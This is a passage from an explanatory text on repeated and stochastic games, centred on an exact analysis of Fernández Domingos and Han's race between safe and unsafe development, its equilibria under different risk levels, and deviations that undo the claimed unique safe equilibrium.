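Three rounds are enough to explain this result. Suppose Ann and Ben both use win-stay, lose-shift and are cooperating in the better game. If Ben defects once, he gets 2. Both players then defect in the worse game and get 0, and in the third round they cooperate there and get 0.2 each. After that they are back in the better game. Ben has earned 2.2 over three rounds in which cooperation would have earned him 3. If the better game never changed, he would get 1 in the third round and break even. With equally weighted rounds, and with b₁ and b₂ for the benefits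 in the two games and c for the cost, the condition is

2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

Without discounting, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium in an unchanging game if b ≥ 2c. When players discount the future, the formula from Hilbe and colleagues implies that the strategy is subgame-perfect in this example if δ is at least about 0.656. If players stay in the better game whatever they do, no δ below 1 is enough.

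Grim needs a δ of at least 0.5 whether or not the game gets worse, because mutual defection earns 0 in both games and a player who defects against Grim therefore loses the same amount. A worse game adds to the punishment only if the players start cooperating again while they are still in it. In the simulations, Grim supported substantial cooperation even in the unchanging games when δ was between 0.9 and 0.99. In longer games, players had time to make mistakes that triggered Grim's permanent punishment, and only the changing game still supported cooperation.

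Hilbe and colleagues also tried all eight ways in which the number of cooperators could determine the next game. At the benefits used above, cooperation evolved only when mutual cooperation led to the better game and mutual defection to the worse one. The game that followed a single defection did not affect the stability of win-stay, lose-shift, because both players defect in the next round and earn 0 in either game. In the different model used in *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2019), however, changing games help cooperation only if a single defection also leads to the worse game. Which defections need to worsen the game to support cooperation therefore depends on how the players respond to them.

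The timing of the damage also matters. In a four-player public-goods game, Hilbe and colleagues varied how quickly the value of contributions fell as more players defected.

| When the value of contributions falls | Cooperation rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fully after one defection | 90% | 0.537 |
| Gradually, with each further defector | 77% | 0.459 |
| Only after everyone defects | 68% | 0.401 |
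| Never | 15% | 0.089 |

Players earned the most under the harshest rule, even though contributions under it were never worth more than under the other rules and were often worth less. Win-stay, lose-shift was an equilibrium in the first three cases, but a newcomer who always defected earned the least when a single defection did the full damage.

One version of the model has a shared hazard like h. After any defection, the players move with some probability to a state in which neither can earn anything more. With δ at 0.999, raising this probability always led to more cooperation, but average payoffs were highest when the probability was small and positive, because a mistaken defection could also end the game. As the probability rose, the most common strategy changed from grim to win-stay, lose-shift, and then to unconditional cooperation as the probability approached 1. Continued cooperation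 is worth about 1,000 points in this game and a defection gains 1, so a probability of about 0.1% is enough to deter defection even if the other player never retaliates.

These players could see which game they were in. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, studied what happens when players can't. In some games, cooperation was possible only if players knew the state of the environment precisely, while in others cooperation was most common when they knew nothing about the state.

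## A race between safe and unsafe play, solved for four strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han's race game makes defection risky but offers a large prize for getting ahead. Two players represent companies developing the same technology. In each round, they simultaneously choose a safe move (cooperating) or an unsafe move (defecting). Unsafe moves bring more points and faster progress, but each one raises the chance that the player will lose everything after winning. Fernández Domingos and Han compare four strategies at three levels of risk. They report that at the highest level, the only equilibrium has both players using Conditionally Safe, the race's version of tit-for-tat.

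### The rules of the race

A safe move takes a player one step forward, and an unsafe move takes them one and a half steps. Both players also get points each round.

| | The other plays safe | The other plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

These payoffs come from the model in *To regulate or not*. Players share a market worth 4 points a round in proportion to their speed, and a player who plays safe loses 1 point to safety work. Two equally fast players get 2 points each before that deduction. If only one plays unsafe, that player is 1.5 times as fast and gets 1.5/2.5 of the market, or 2.4 points, while the safe player gets 1.6, or 0.6 after safety work. The 2026 game leaves out the earlier model's chance that unsafe play is discovered and earns nothing that round.

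The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ends with probability 0.2, so the average length is 5 + 0.8/0.2 = 9 rounds. One race in five stops after exactly five rounds, and about one in ten lasts fifteen or more. From round five onwards, the players don't know whether the current round is the last, so they can't use backward induction, which starts from a known final round.

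When the race ends, the player who has gone further wins a prize of 100 points. If the players are level, each gets 50. A player who wins or ties then faces a private risk of a setback, equal to the maximum private risk p times the share of that player's moves that were unsafe. With p = 0.6, a winner who played unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of a setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same game to study language models, specifies that a setback wipes out the points from every round as well as the prize, and that a player who finishes behind never faces the risk, however often they played unsafe.

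An unsafe move always earns a player 1.4 points more than a safe one and always costs the other player 0.4 points, whatever the other does in that round. Over a race of W rounds, a player who makes n unsafe moves against an opponent who makes m therefore earns

W + 1.4n − 0.4m

before the prize. The player's progress is W + n/2 steps, so whoever has made more unsafe moves wins. The order of the moves affects the result only through the other player's responses.

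Suppose a race lasts six rounds, and Ann plays unsafe twice and Ben once. Ann finishes with 7 steps to Ben's 6.5, so she wins the 100-point prize in addition to her 8.4 points from the rounds. With p = 0.6, her risk of losing all her points is 0.6 × 2/6 = 20%, so she expects 86.7 points. Ben keeps his 6.6 points for certain. If he had played unsafe once more, the two would have tied, and each would have expected 80% of 58 points, or 46.4.

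### From Deadlock to a dilemma

In the usual notation, a single round has T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. This is the payoff order of Deadlock, in which both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If the game consisted only of these rounds, a threat to stop cooperating would not deter either player from defecting.

The prize alone doesn't change this. Two players who always play safe tie and earn 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points on average. Two who always play unsafe also tie, and without any risk they would earn 50 + 9 × 2 = 68. The risk reduces this to 68(1 − p), which is less than 59 when

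p > 9/68 ≈ 0.132.

Above this value, the players face a dilemma only over the whole race, because unsafe play still earns more in each round but both would be better off if both played safe throughout.

In *To regulate or not*, the risk must be higher than in the 2026 game before mutual safety is better for both players than mutual unsafe play. The race ends when someone completes a fixed number of steps, so two unsafe players reach the prize in two thirds of the time that two safe players need. When the prize far outweighs the round payoffs, the time saved makes mutual unsafe play better for both until the risk exceeds one third. In the 2026 game, speed decides who wins but doesn't affect when the race ends. Two unsafe players therefore gain only the extra point per round, and a fairly small risk to the prize cancels that gain.

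### Always Safe against Always Unsafe

The simplest comparison uses only the two unconditional strategies, Always Safe (AS) and Always Unsafe (AU). When they meet, the AU player wins every race and expects (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p). The AS player expects 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.

Two AS players are in equilibrium if neither gains by switching to AU, which requires 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), or p ≥ 0.515. Two AU players are in equilibrium if 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, or p ≤ 0.921. Fernández Domingos and Han give the same two thresholds. When race totals replace one-round payoffs, the choice between AS and AU takes the form of three of the games described at the start, depending on p.

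| Maximum private risk p | Order of the race totals | Game | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.132 | T > P > R > S | Deadlock | AU–AU |
| 0.132 to 0.515 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma | AU–AU |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | R > T > P > S | Stag Hunt | AS–AS and AU–AU |
| Above 0.921 | R > T and S > P | Safe play dominates | AS–AS |

In the Stag Hunt range, the better choice depends on what a player expects the opponent to do. At p = 0.6, AS earns more only if there is more than about a 68% chance that the opponent also uses it. At p = 0.9, a 3% chance is enough, because winning by constant unsafe play is then worth only about 12 points.

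### Five pairings with a conditional player

The other two strategies are Conditionally Safe (CS), which is tit-for-tat, and Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS), which is suspicious tit-for-tat. The next table shows the first six rounds of the most important pairings. S stands for a safe move, not the sucker's payoff, and U stands for an unsafe move.

| First player | Second player | First player's moves | Second player's moves | Result after W rounds |
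|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS | CS | S S S S S S | S S S S S S | Tie without risk |
| CAS | CAS | U U U U U U | U U U U U U | Tie, each with risk p |
| CAS | AS | U S S S S S | S S S S S S | CAS wins with risk p/W |
| CS | AU | S U U U U U | U U U U U U | AU wins with risk p |
| CS | CAS | S U S U S U | U S U S U S | CAS wins if W is odd, tie if W is even |

Fernández Domingos and Han estimated the totals for every pairing with a conditional player by simulating 10,000 races. The rules are simple enough to allow exact values, so we calculated the totals and thresholds below directly.

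Two CS players earn 59 each, the same as two AS players, because both pairs make the same moves. Two CAS players earn 68(1 − p) each, as two AU players do.

Against AS, a CAS player makes one unsafe move and wins by half a step. The total before the risk is 100 + W + 1.4, which averages 110.4. The risk is p/W, so the expected loss depends on the average of 1/W:

(0.2/0.8⁵) × (ln 5 − 0.8 − 0.8²/2 − 0.8³/3 − 0.8⁴/4) ≈ 0.1321.

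This is higher than 1/9 because short races raise the average of 1/W more than long races lower it. It is close to the 0.132 threshold above only by coincidence. The expected loss is p(101.4 × 0.1321 + 1) = 14.4p, which leaves the CAS player with 110.4 − 14.4p. The AS player earns 0.6 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 8.6.

Against AU, a CS player loses half a step in the first round and never makes it up, because both play unsafe from round two on. The CS player earns 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 on average and faces no risk. The AU player earns 2.4 + 8 × 2 = 18.4 from the rounds and wins the prize, for an expected total of 118.4(1 − p).

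When CS meets CAS, the players take turns playing unsafe. The CAS player is half a step ahead after every odd round, and the two are level after every even round. The race has an odd number of rounds with probability 0.2/(1 − 0.8²) = 5/9. The table gives average totals for each case.

| Number of rounds | Probability | CAS before risk | CAS's risk | CS before risk | CS's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
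| Odd | 5/9 | 113.7 | p(W + 1)/(2W), about 0.57p | 11.9 | None |
| Even | 4/9 | 64.3 | p/2 | 64.3 | p/2 |

For the CS player, the two cases add up to (5/9) × 11.9 + (4/9) × 64.3 ≈ 35.2. The risk applies only to the ties, which contribute 28.6 of this total, and reduces it by 28.6 × p/2 = 14.3p, so the CS player expects 35.2 − 14.3p. For the CAS player, the same sum is 91.8. The risk reduces it by 35.9p in the races won outright and 14.3p in the ties, so the CAS player expects 91.8 − 50.2p.

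### The complete table

Each entry is the expected total for the strategy on the left.

| | Against AS | Against AU | Against CS | Against CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AS** | 59 | 5.4 | 59 | 8.6 |
| **AU** | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) | 118.4(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |
| **CS** | 59 | 16.6 | 59 | 35.2 − 14.3p |
| **CAS** | 110.4 − 14.4p | 68(1 − p) | 91.8 − 50.2p | 68(1 − p) |

Fernández Domingos and Han used p = 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 in their experiment. The totals at those values are below, with the best replies to each opponent in bold.

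| p | Strategy | Against AS | Against AU | Against CS | Against CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | AS | 59 | 5.4 | 59 | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | AU | **109.4** | **61.2** | **106.6** | **61.2** |
| 0.1 | CS | 59 | 16.6 | 59 | 33.8 |
| 0.1 | CAS | 109.0 | **61.2** | 86.8 | **61.2** |
| 0.6 | AS | 59 | 5.4 | 59 | 8.6 |
| 0.6 | AU | 48.6 | **27.2** | 47.4 | **27.2** |
| 0.6 | CS | 59 | 16.6 | 59 | 26.6 |
| 0.6 | CAS | **101.8** | **27.2** | **61.6** | **27.2** |
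| 0.9 | AS | 59 | 5.4 | **59** | 8.6 |
| 0.9 | AU | 12.2 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.9 | CS | 59 | **16.6** | **59** | **22.4** |
| 0.9 | CAS | **97.4** | 6.8 | 46.6 | 6.8 |

At p = 0.1, AU is a best reply to all four strategies. At p = 0.6, CAS is a best reply to all four. At p = 0.9, CS is a best reply to every strategy except unconditionally safe play.

### Why a lead is cheap against AS and expensive against CS

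A CAS player needs only one unsafe move to beat an AS player. The opponent never responds, so the half-step lead lasts until the end, and the share of unsafe moves shrinks with every round. Even at p = 0.9, the average risk is only about 12%, and the CAS player expects 97.4 points, compared with 59 for a player who ties by matching the opponent's safe moves. At p = 1, the maximum, the CAS player would still expect 96, so two AS players are never in equilibrium when CAS is available. When AU was the only alternative, mutual safety was stable from p = 0.515, because an AU player has to play unsafe in every round and take the full risk.

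Against CS, the CAS player makes the same unsafe opening move. In round two, the CS player responds with an unsafe move and draws level, while the CAS player copies the CS player's safe opening. The CAS player then regains the lead in round three with another unsafe move. By the end of the race, at least half of the CAS player's moves have been unsafe. At p = 0.9, the chance of a setback is 45% after a tie and about 51% after a win.

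At p = 0.9, the CAS player's expected total falls from 97.4 against AS to 46.6 against CS, a difference of 50.9 points before rounding. The exchange of unsafe moves adds 3.6 points from the rounds, but ties reduce the expected prize by 22.2, and the extra risk takes away another 32.3. A CS player deters an unsafe opening partly by catching up and partly by leaving the opponent with a riskier record. The second effect grows with p, and it matters only because the opponent still wins or ties.

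An AU player keeps the half-step lead over a CS player throughout and wins every race, but it bears the full risk p, so winning is worth only 11.8 points at p = 0.9.

### Why finishing second can pay

A CS player who meets an AU player plays safe in the first round and unsafe in every round after that. The AU player is always half a step ahead, so only the AU player faces the risk, and the CS player keeps every point it earns in the rounds. If both players faced the risk, the CS player would gain almost nothing from playing this way.

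At low risk, the CS player does poorly against the AU player. When p = 0.1, a player who matched the AU player's unsafe moves from the start would expect 61.2 points, while the CS player gets 16.6. When p = 0.9, the matching player would expect only 6.8 points, and the CS player still gets 16.6. Above a p of about 0.860, the CS player loses the race but expects more points than the AU player, because 16.6 exceeds 118.4(1 − p).

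An AS player also finishes behind and avoids the risk, but gets only 5.4 points because it keeps paying for safety work and leaves most of the market to the opponent. The CS player does better because it falls behind once and then plays unsafe at no further risk. At high p, retaliation therefore benefits the player who retaliates, regardless of its effect on the opponent.

The fixed cost k in the earlier examples applied even to retaliatory defections, but in the race, a player who retaliates while behind and finishes second bears no cost for the unsafe move. For a winner with 110 points after nine rounds, each unsafe move has cost about 110p/9 = 12.2p. At p = 0.9, that is 11 points, nearly eight times the 1.4 points that the move earned.

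In *To regulate or not*, CS players also bear no risk when they lose to AU. The paper examines a variant in which the loser shares the damage, giving up a fraction γ of their payoff when the winner has a setback. In the 2026 game, this would cut the CS player's expected payoff from 16.6 to 16.6(1 − γp). With γ at one half, CS would be a better reply to AU than AU itself only when p is above about 0.861. With γ at 1, the CS player would expect 16.6(1 − p), which is never more than 68(1 − p), so two AU players would be in equilibrium at every level of risk. When the prize far outweighs the round payoffs, a trailing player has little to lose, and *To regulate or not* found that sharing the damage made little difference in that case.

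### Which pairs are in equilibrium

Three comparisons settle when two players with the same strategy are in equilibrium. They need the totals to two decimal places.

Two CAS players expect 68(1 − p) each. The best alternative for either is CS, which earns 35.22 − 14.30p against CAS. They are in equilibrium if

68(1 − p) ≥ 35.22 − 14.30p, or p ≤ 32.78/53.70 ≈ 0.610.

Two CS players expect 59 each. If one switches to CAS, that player expects 91.78 − 50.25p, so they are in equilibrium if

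59 ≥ 91.78 − 50.25p, or p ≥ 32.78/50.25 ≈ 0.652.

A switch from CS to AU would already have stopped paying at p = 0.502, because AU takes on more risk.

Two AU players also expect 68(1 − p), but a player who switches to CS gets 16.6. They are in equilibrium if

68(1 − p) ≥ 16.6, or p ≤ 0.756.

Two players with different strategies can also be in equilibrium. AU and CAS earn the same against each other as against themselves, so they form an equilibrium as long as neither player would gain by switching to CS, which is true up to 0.610. CS and CAS are best replies to each other between 0.610 and 0.652. There are therefore only a few equilibria in which neither player randomises.

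| Maximum private risk p | Pairs in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.610 | AU–AU, AU–CAS, CAS–CAS |
| 0.610 to 0.652 | AU–AU, CS–CAS |
| 0.652 to 0.756 | AU–AU, CS–CS |
| Above 0.756 | CS–CS |

The alternating pair is an equilibrium throughout the gap between the ranges for CAS and CS, as tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat were in the running example. In this game, AU–AU is also an equilibrium throughout the gap and beyond it. At p = 0.7, two CS players expect 59 points each and two AU players expect 20.4 each, yet neither AU player can gain by changing strategy alone. CS–CS becomes the only equilibrium pair when the risk is high enough that AU–AU is no longer an equilibrium, which is well above the risk at which CS–CS becomes stable. Whether it is the only one also depends on which other strategies the players could use.

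At the experiment's three risk levels, these results agree with those of Fernández Domingos and Han, who list AU and CAS as the equilibrium strategies at 0.1 and 0.6, and CS at 0.9. The margin at 0.6 is small. Two CAS players expect 27.2 each, and a player who switched to CS would expect 26.6. For comparison, an average over 10,000 simulated races would typically be off by about 0.2.

For p between 0.610 and 0.756, the exact totals contradict Fernández Domingos and Han's claim that the pairs made up of AU and CAS are either all equilibria or none of them are. They base the claim on the two strategies behaving identically when matched with each other, but an equilibrium also depends on how each strategy responds to a player who switches to something else. If one player switches to CS, an AU opponent stays unsafe and keeps the lead. A CAS opponent copies the safe opening, which lets the player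 who switched draw level every second round and share the prize in four ninths of races. At p = 0.7, switching to CS earns 16.6 against AU and 25.2 against CAS, compared with 20.4 for not switching, so AU–AU is an equilibrium there and CAS–CAS isn't.

### Dominance among the four strategies

CS weakly dominates AS at every level of risk. Both earn 59 against AS and against CS, because neither player in those pairings ever makes an unsafe move. Against AU, CS earns 16.6 and AS earns 5.4. Against CAS, CS earns at least 20.9, its total when p is 1, and AS earns 8.6.

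In the running example at δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat lost this dominance because retaliating against suspicious tit-for-tat had a lower payoff than returning to mutual cooperation. In the race, however, taking turns at playing unsafe averages 1.5 points a round, compared with 1 for mutual safety. A player who doesn't retaliate against an unsafe first move also loses the race by half a step every time. A player who does retaliate shares the prize whenever the race stops after an even number of rounds.

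AU and CAS both open with an unsafe move, and whether one weakly dominates the other depends on p. They earn the same against each other and against themselves, so their payoffs can differ only against AS and CS, which open with a safe move. CAS earns more than AU against AS when p exceeds 0.104, and against CS when p exceeds 0.391. AU therefore weakly dominates CAS below 0.104, and CAS weakly dominates AU above 0.391. From 0.391 upwards, each conditional strategy weakly dominates the unconditional strategy with the same first move.

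| p | Strict dominance | Weak dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | AU over AS and CS; CAS over AS and CS | AU over CAS; CS over AS |
| 0.6 | CAS over AS and CS | CAS over AU; CS over AS |
| 0.9 | CS over AU | CAS over AU; CS over AS |

At p = 0.6, CAS does at least as well as each of the other three strategies, whatever the opponent plays. If both players choose it, each expects 27.2 points, less than half of the 59 that two safe players would each earn. As in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players do worse by following the dominant strategy than by cooperating, but here the dominant strategy is conditional.

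At p = 0.9, no strategy dominates all the others. CS comes close, but against AS it earns 59 while CAS earns 97.4. CAS does not dominate AS in the usual sense, although Fernández Domingos and Han describe it as strictly dominating AS at every risk level they consider. CAS is always the better reply to AS, but at 0.9 AS earns more than CAS against both CS (59 compared with 46.6) and CAS (8.6 compared with 6.8).

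A player can still arrive at CS by ruling out strategies in turn. CS strictly dominates AU at p = 0.9 and also weakly dominates AS. If both players discard AU and AS, only CS and CAS remain, and CS earns more than CAS against either one. Discarding AS is less secure than discarding AU, because an AS player loses nothing as long as the opponent uses CS. If the opponent expects AS to be likely enough, CAS becomes the better reply again.

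## What the claim of a unique equilibrium depends on

At a maximum private risk of p = 0.9, CS–CS is the only equilibrium pair among the race's four strategies if neither player randomises. If players may randomise, there are other equilibria, but players make the same moves in them as in CS–CS. If players may use any strategy, CS–CS is no longer an equilibrium. If losers bore the risk as well as winners, mutual unsafe play would be an equilibrium again. The totals that show this are new calculations from the rules of the race, and Fernández Domingos and Han do not report them.

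### Mixing CS with AS

AS earns 59 against CS, exactly what CS earns against itself, so a player who expects CS has no reason to prefer one to the other. Suppose Ben uses AS with probability x and CS otherwise. Ann then expects 59 from either AS or CS, and at most about 12 from AU. CAS would earn her 97.4 if Ben turns out to be using AS and 46.6 if he is using CS, so it is no improvement as long as

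97.4x + 46.6(1 − x) ≤ 59, or x ≤ 0.24.

Any pair of strategies in which each player uses AS up to about 24% of the time, and CS otherwise, is therefore an equilibrium. The limit rises with the risk, from about 11% at p = 0.756 to 32% at p = 1.

At p = 0.9 there are no other equilibria. CS strictly dominates AU, so neither player uses AU. If Ann used CAS with any positive probability, Ben would do better with CS than with AS, so he would use only CS or CAS. But CS earns more than CAS against both CS and CAS, so Ann would have no reason to use CAS. In every equilibrium, then, both players make only safe moves and expect 59 points. The outcome is therefore unique within Fernández Domingos and Han's set of strategies, although more than one pair of strategies produces it. They looked only for equilibria without randomising, so the mixed equilibria don't contradict their result.

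### Better replies to CS

*Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) uses the term "restricted equilibrium" for a case in which no player gains by switching to another strategy from a limited set. CS–CS meets that definition, but it is not an equilibrium when players can choose from a wider set, because a player can then gain by switching to some simple strategies.

Suppose Ben uses CS and Ann plays safe in every round except the fifth.

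| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | S | S | S | S | U | S | S | S |
| Ben (CS) | S | S | S | S | S | U | S | S |

One race in five ends after round five, and Ann then wins by half a step. In any longer race, Ben's unsafe move in round six lets him catch up, and they share the prize. Compared with safe play throughout, Ann's unsafe move adds 0.2 × 50 = 10 points of expected prize and about 1.1 points from the rounds. At p = 0.9, the risk it creates reduces her expected payoff by 8.8 points. She expects about 61.3 points in total, more than the 59 she would get from CS.

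She can do better still by playing unsafe in every round from some point on. She then wins every race that reaches that point.

| Ann's moves against CS | Total at p = 0.9 | Total at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe throughout | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe in round five only | 61.3 | 60.3 |
| Unsafe from round five | 64.5 | 58.9 |
| Unsafe from round six | 67.0 | 62.9 |
| Unsafe from round seven | 67.7 | 64.7 |
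| Unsafe from round eight | 67.4 | 65.2 |

Waiting a little beyond round five raises the payoff because it keeps the share of unsafe moves down, although the race is tied if it ends early. Another plan may earn even more, but one profitable deviation is enough to show that CS–CS is not an equilibrium. The single unsafe move in round five is profitable at every level of risk, including p = 1.

### Why retaliation comes too late

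A CS player copies each of the opponent's moves one round later. So when the race stops, Ben has copied all of Ann's moves except her last. She is half a step ahead if that move was unsafe, and level with him if it was safe. Her earlier moves don't affect who wins.

This explains why CAS does badly against CS while the late deviations do well. A CAS player opens with an unsafe move in a round that cannot be the last, and so takes on risk before the move could win the race. From round five onwards, each round has a one-in-five chance of ending the race before the opponent can respond.

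Harsher retaliation would not deter Ann either. If she stays unsafe from round seven, a Grim opponent makes the same moves as a CS opponent and remains half a step behind. Ben cannot catch up whatever he does, because he sees her first unsafe move only after she has taken the lead. From then on, two unsafe players advance at the same speed. The most he can do is play unsafe to reduce her points from the rounds, and the totals in the table already allow for that. So no Nash equilibrium has both players playing safe in every round, at any value of p and under any threat.

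In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat passes the test that CS fails, provided δ is high enough, because a defector has to accept a loss to restore cooperation. In the race, the player who defects first can keep the resulting lead, which is worth half of a 100-point prize.

García and van Veelen give a general method for checking a strategy in a repeated game against every alternative without going through them one by one. The method treats the opponent as a machine with a few internal states and finds the most a player could earn from each state onwards. Applying it to the race would require those values to depend also on the round number and on how many unsafe moves each player has made.

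### Adding a fifth strategy

The effect on the four-strategy game is easiest to see by adding one of these deviations, Late Unsafe, which plays safe in the first four rounds and unsafe from the fifth on, whatever the opponent does. The table gives expected totals at p = 0.9.

| Opponent | Late Unsafe earns | CS earns | Opponent earns against Late Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 65.1 | 59 | 7.0 |
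| AU | 12.4 | 16.6 | 12.0 |
| CS | 64.5 | 59 | 12.6 |
| CAS | 35.5 | 22.4 | 35.5 |
| Late Unsafe | 35.5 | 12.6 | 35.5 |

CS still strictly dominates AU. But once the players have ruled out AU, Late Unsafe earns more than both CS and AS against every remaining strategy. Eliminating dominated strategies one after another, which led to CS when there were four strategies, now removes CS. Two Late Unsafe players are in equilibrium, and so are a Late Unsafe player and a CAS player, who always tie. Each player expects 35.5 points, compared with the 59 that two CS players would earn.

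Adding a sixth strategy, which switches to unsafe play in round four, would upset this equilibrium too, because a player using it beats Late Unsafe every time and expects 51.7 points.

Adding strategies can also change how a population behaves over time. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) compares a simple set of strategies with a larger one that allows different responses to unexpected play in round one. When new strategies appear rarely, a population with the simple set settles into a fixed state. With the larger set, the population instead cycles for some payoffs, and cooperation returns after periods of defection.

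### If losers also bore the risk

The only reason AU–AU is not an equilibrium at p = 0.9 is that second place is safe, so a player who switches to CS earns 16.6 instead of 6.8.

If everyone who has played unsafe instead faced the risk, whether they won or lost, a CS player's average chance of a setback against AU would be about 78%, and its expected total would fall from 16.6 to 3.3. AS would earn 5.4, and CAS would earn 6.8, the same as AU. Neither player would gain by switching, so AU–AU would be an equilibrium at p = 0.9 and remain one up to p = 0.921, where AS becomes the better reply.

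With only the four strategies available, CS–CS would also be an equilibrium, because the change does not affect players who win or tie. At p = 0.9 there would then be two equilibria, one worth 59 points to each player and the other 6.8. In the unrestricted race, the deviations that defeat CS–CS would still be profitable, because the player who makes them never loses.

Neither rule is obviously right. A company that cuts corners and comes second might escape harm because nobody uses its product, or it might have the same accident as the winner. *To regulate or not* is ambiguous about which rule applies. Its description of the model ties a player's risk to how often that player ignored safety, without exempting losers, but its payoff table does not reduce what a CS player earns against AU.

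### Choosing among several equilibria

The folk theorem implies that patient players in an ordinary repeated game have many equilibria when every strategy is available, so a claim that there is only one often means that the model allows only a few strategies. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the race, because most of the payoff there depends on who is ahead at the end. But the race can also have several equilibria, and game theorists have proposed various ways to choose among them.

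One way to narrow down the equilibria is to ask which of them survive small mistakes. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* dates Reinhard Selten's version of this idea, the "trembling hand", to around 1973. Suppose Ben means to use some mixture of AS and CS but has a tiny chance of using AU or CAS by mistake. Ann does equally well with AS and CS when he makes no mistake, and better with CS when he does, so she should use CS alone. This rules out the mixtures with AS and leaves CS–CS as the only equilibrium among the four strategies at p = 0.9. The test can't make CS–CS an equilibrium in the unrestricted race, because it only selects among pairs that are already equilibria.

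Another approach, which the same survey credits to John Harsanyi and Selten, is risk dominance. Of two strategies, the risk-dominant one earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to use either. This criterion can select a different equilibrium from the simpler rule of choosing the one in which both players earn more. At p = 0.6, two AS players earn 59 each and two AU players earn 27.2 each, but AU risk-dominates AS because its payoffs against the two strategies total 75.8, compared with 64.4 for AS. If CS replaces AS, the totals are 75.6 for CS and 74.6 for AU, so CS risk-dominates AU, as it does whenever p is above 0.594.

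In *To regulate or not*, the case for safe play depends on risk dominance rather than on a unique equilibrium. When the prize outweighs everything else, a player who switches from AU to AS or CS gives up nearly all of the expected payoff, so AU–AU remains an equilibrium until p is close to 1. Safe play risk-dominates unsafe play if half a prize is worth more than the unsafe player's two possible gains together. Those gains are s prizes against a safe player and s/2 against an unsafe one, where s is the speed of unsafe play, which shortens the time needed to reach the prize. Both are subject to the risk, so the condition is

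1/2 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5 and two competitors, p must be above about 0.78. With five competitors, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who always plays unsafe.

The rule about losers also affects when CS risk-dominates AU. In a very long race, where the payoffs from each round outweigh the prize, CS does so when p is above 0.25, given the payoffs used so far and no chance that unsafe play is discovered. If losers share the damage in full, the threshold is 0.5.

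Evolutionary stability is too strict, and neutral stability too lenient, to single out one equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. García and van Veelen report that when the game is long enough, no strategy is evolutionarily stable, because there is always another that does equally well. A neutrally stable strategy only has to do at least as well as any rare newcomer, and infinitely many strategies do.

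### The case for a short list of strategies

A model has to leave out most strategies. People playing a game for twenty minutes don't choose from an infinite set, and a strategy nobody would think of using cannot upset an equilibrium in practice. If players choose among a few simple rules, a model may only have to include those.

Fernández Domingos and Han defend their four strategies with evidence from their experiment, in which the opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of unsafe play and a player's own first move also helped to predict later ones. They therefore included both CS and CAS. They add that rules like tit-for-tat are among those researchers most often infer from play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They say they aimed to capture the main patterns of conditional play in a model simple enough to analyse, not to reproduce each individual's behaviour.

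Researchers also routinely use short lists of strategies when a game is too complicated to solve in full. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey a method in which researchers simulate a few strategies against each other and solve the resulting payoff table. They then use the solution to decide which strategies to add, and repeat the process. An equilibrium of the short list may therefore stop being an equilibrium when more strategies are added.

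Researchers who use this method measure how far a result is from equilibrium by its regret, the most any player could gain by switching strategies. CS–CS has zero regret among the four strategies at p = 0.9, but in the unrestricted race its regret is at least 8.7 points, or 15% of what each player earns. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) suggests judging a short list of strategies by whether it contains a solution, or a near-solution, of the full game. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) similarly tests an equilibrium among a few trading strategies by using a learning algorithm to search a larger set for a more profitable reply.

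How much the 15% shortfall matters depends on what the model is for. At the experiment's exchange rate, 8.7 points were worth about 17 pence, and a player might well not notice the chance to earn them. The defence of short lists is therefore reasonable if the claim is only that people who choose among these four rules, and learn which one earns the most, have no reason to switch from CS to another of them. It doesn't support the stronger claim that high risk gives a rational player no reason to abandon conditional caution.

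Even as a description of what people do, the list needs more support. Late Unsafe takes more memory than CS, since a machine needs five internal states to play it and only two to play CS. But the participants didn't have to keep count, because the instructions stated when the race could end and the results screen showed the round number. Under those conditions, it is plausible that participants would think of holding back until a round that could be the last.

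CS and CAS are also only approximations of how participants responded to being ahead or behind. An approximation may match the overall frequency of unsafe moves and still give the wrong equilibrium, because an equilibrium depends on how a strategy responds to every deviation, including rare ones.

Justifying leaving a strategy out requires evidence that people seldom use it, not just that they often use the ones included. The main regressions behind the four strategies have no term for the round number, so they cannot show whether players saved their unsafe moves for rounds that might end the race.

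## Which strategies spread when success is imitated

In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy, but that doesn't explain how the players came to use those strategies. Evolutionary models start with a population of players who meet in pairs and copy others who earn more. Occasionally a player switches to a random strategy, called a mutation. Tit-for-tat can disappear from such a population even though it is an equilibrium strategy.

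### Why tit-for-tat is not evolutionarily stable

As in the study of animal contests, an evolutionarily stable strategy must earn more than any rare newcomer. If residents and newcomers do equally well against residents, the residents must do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.

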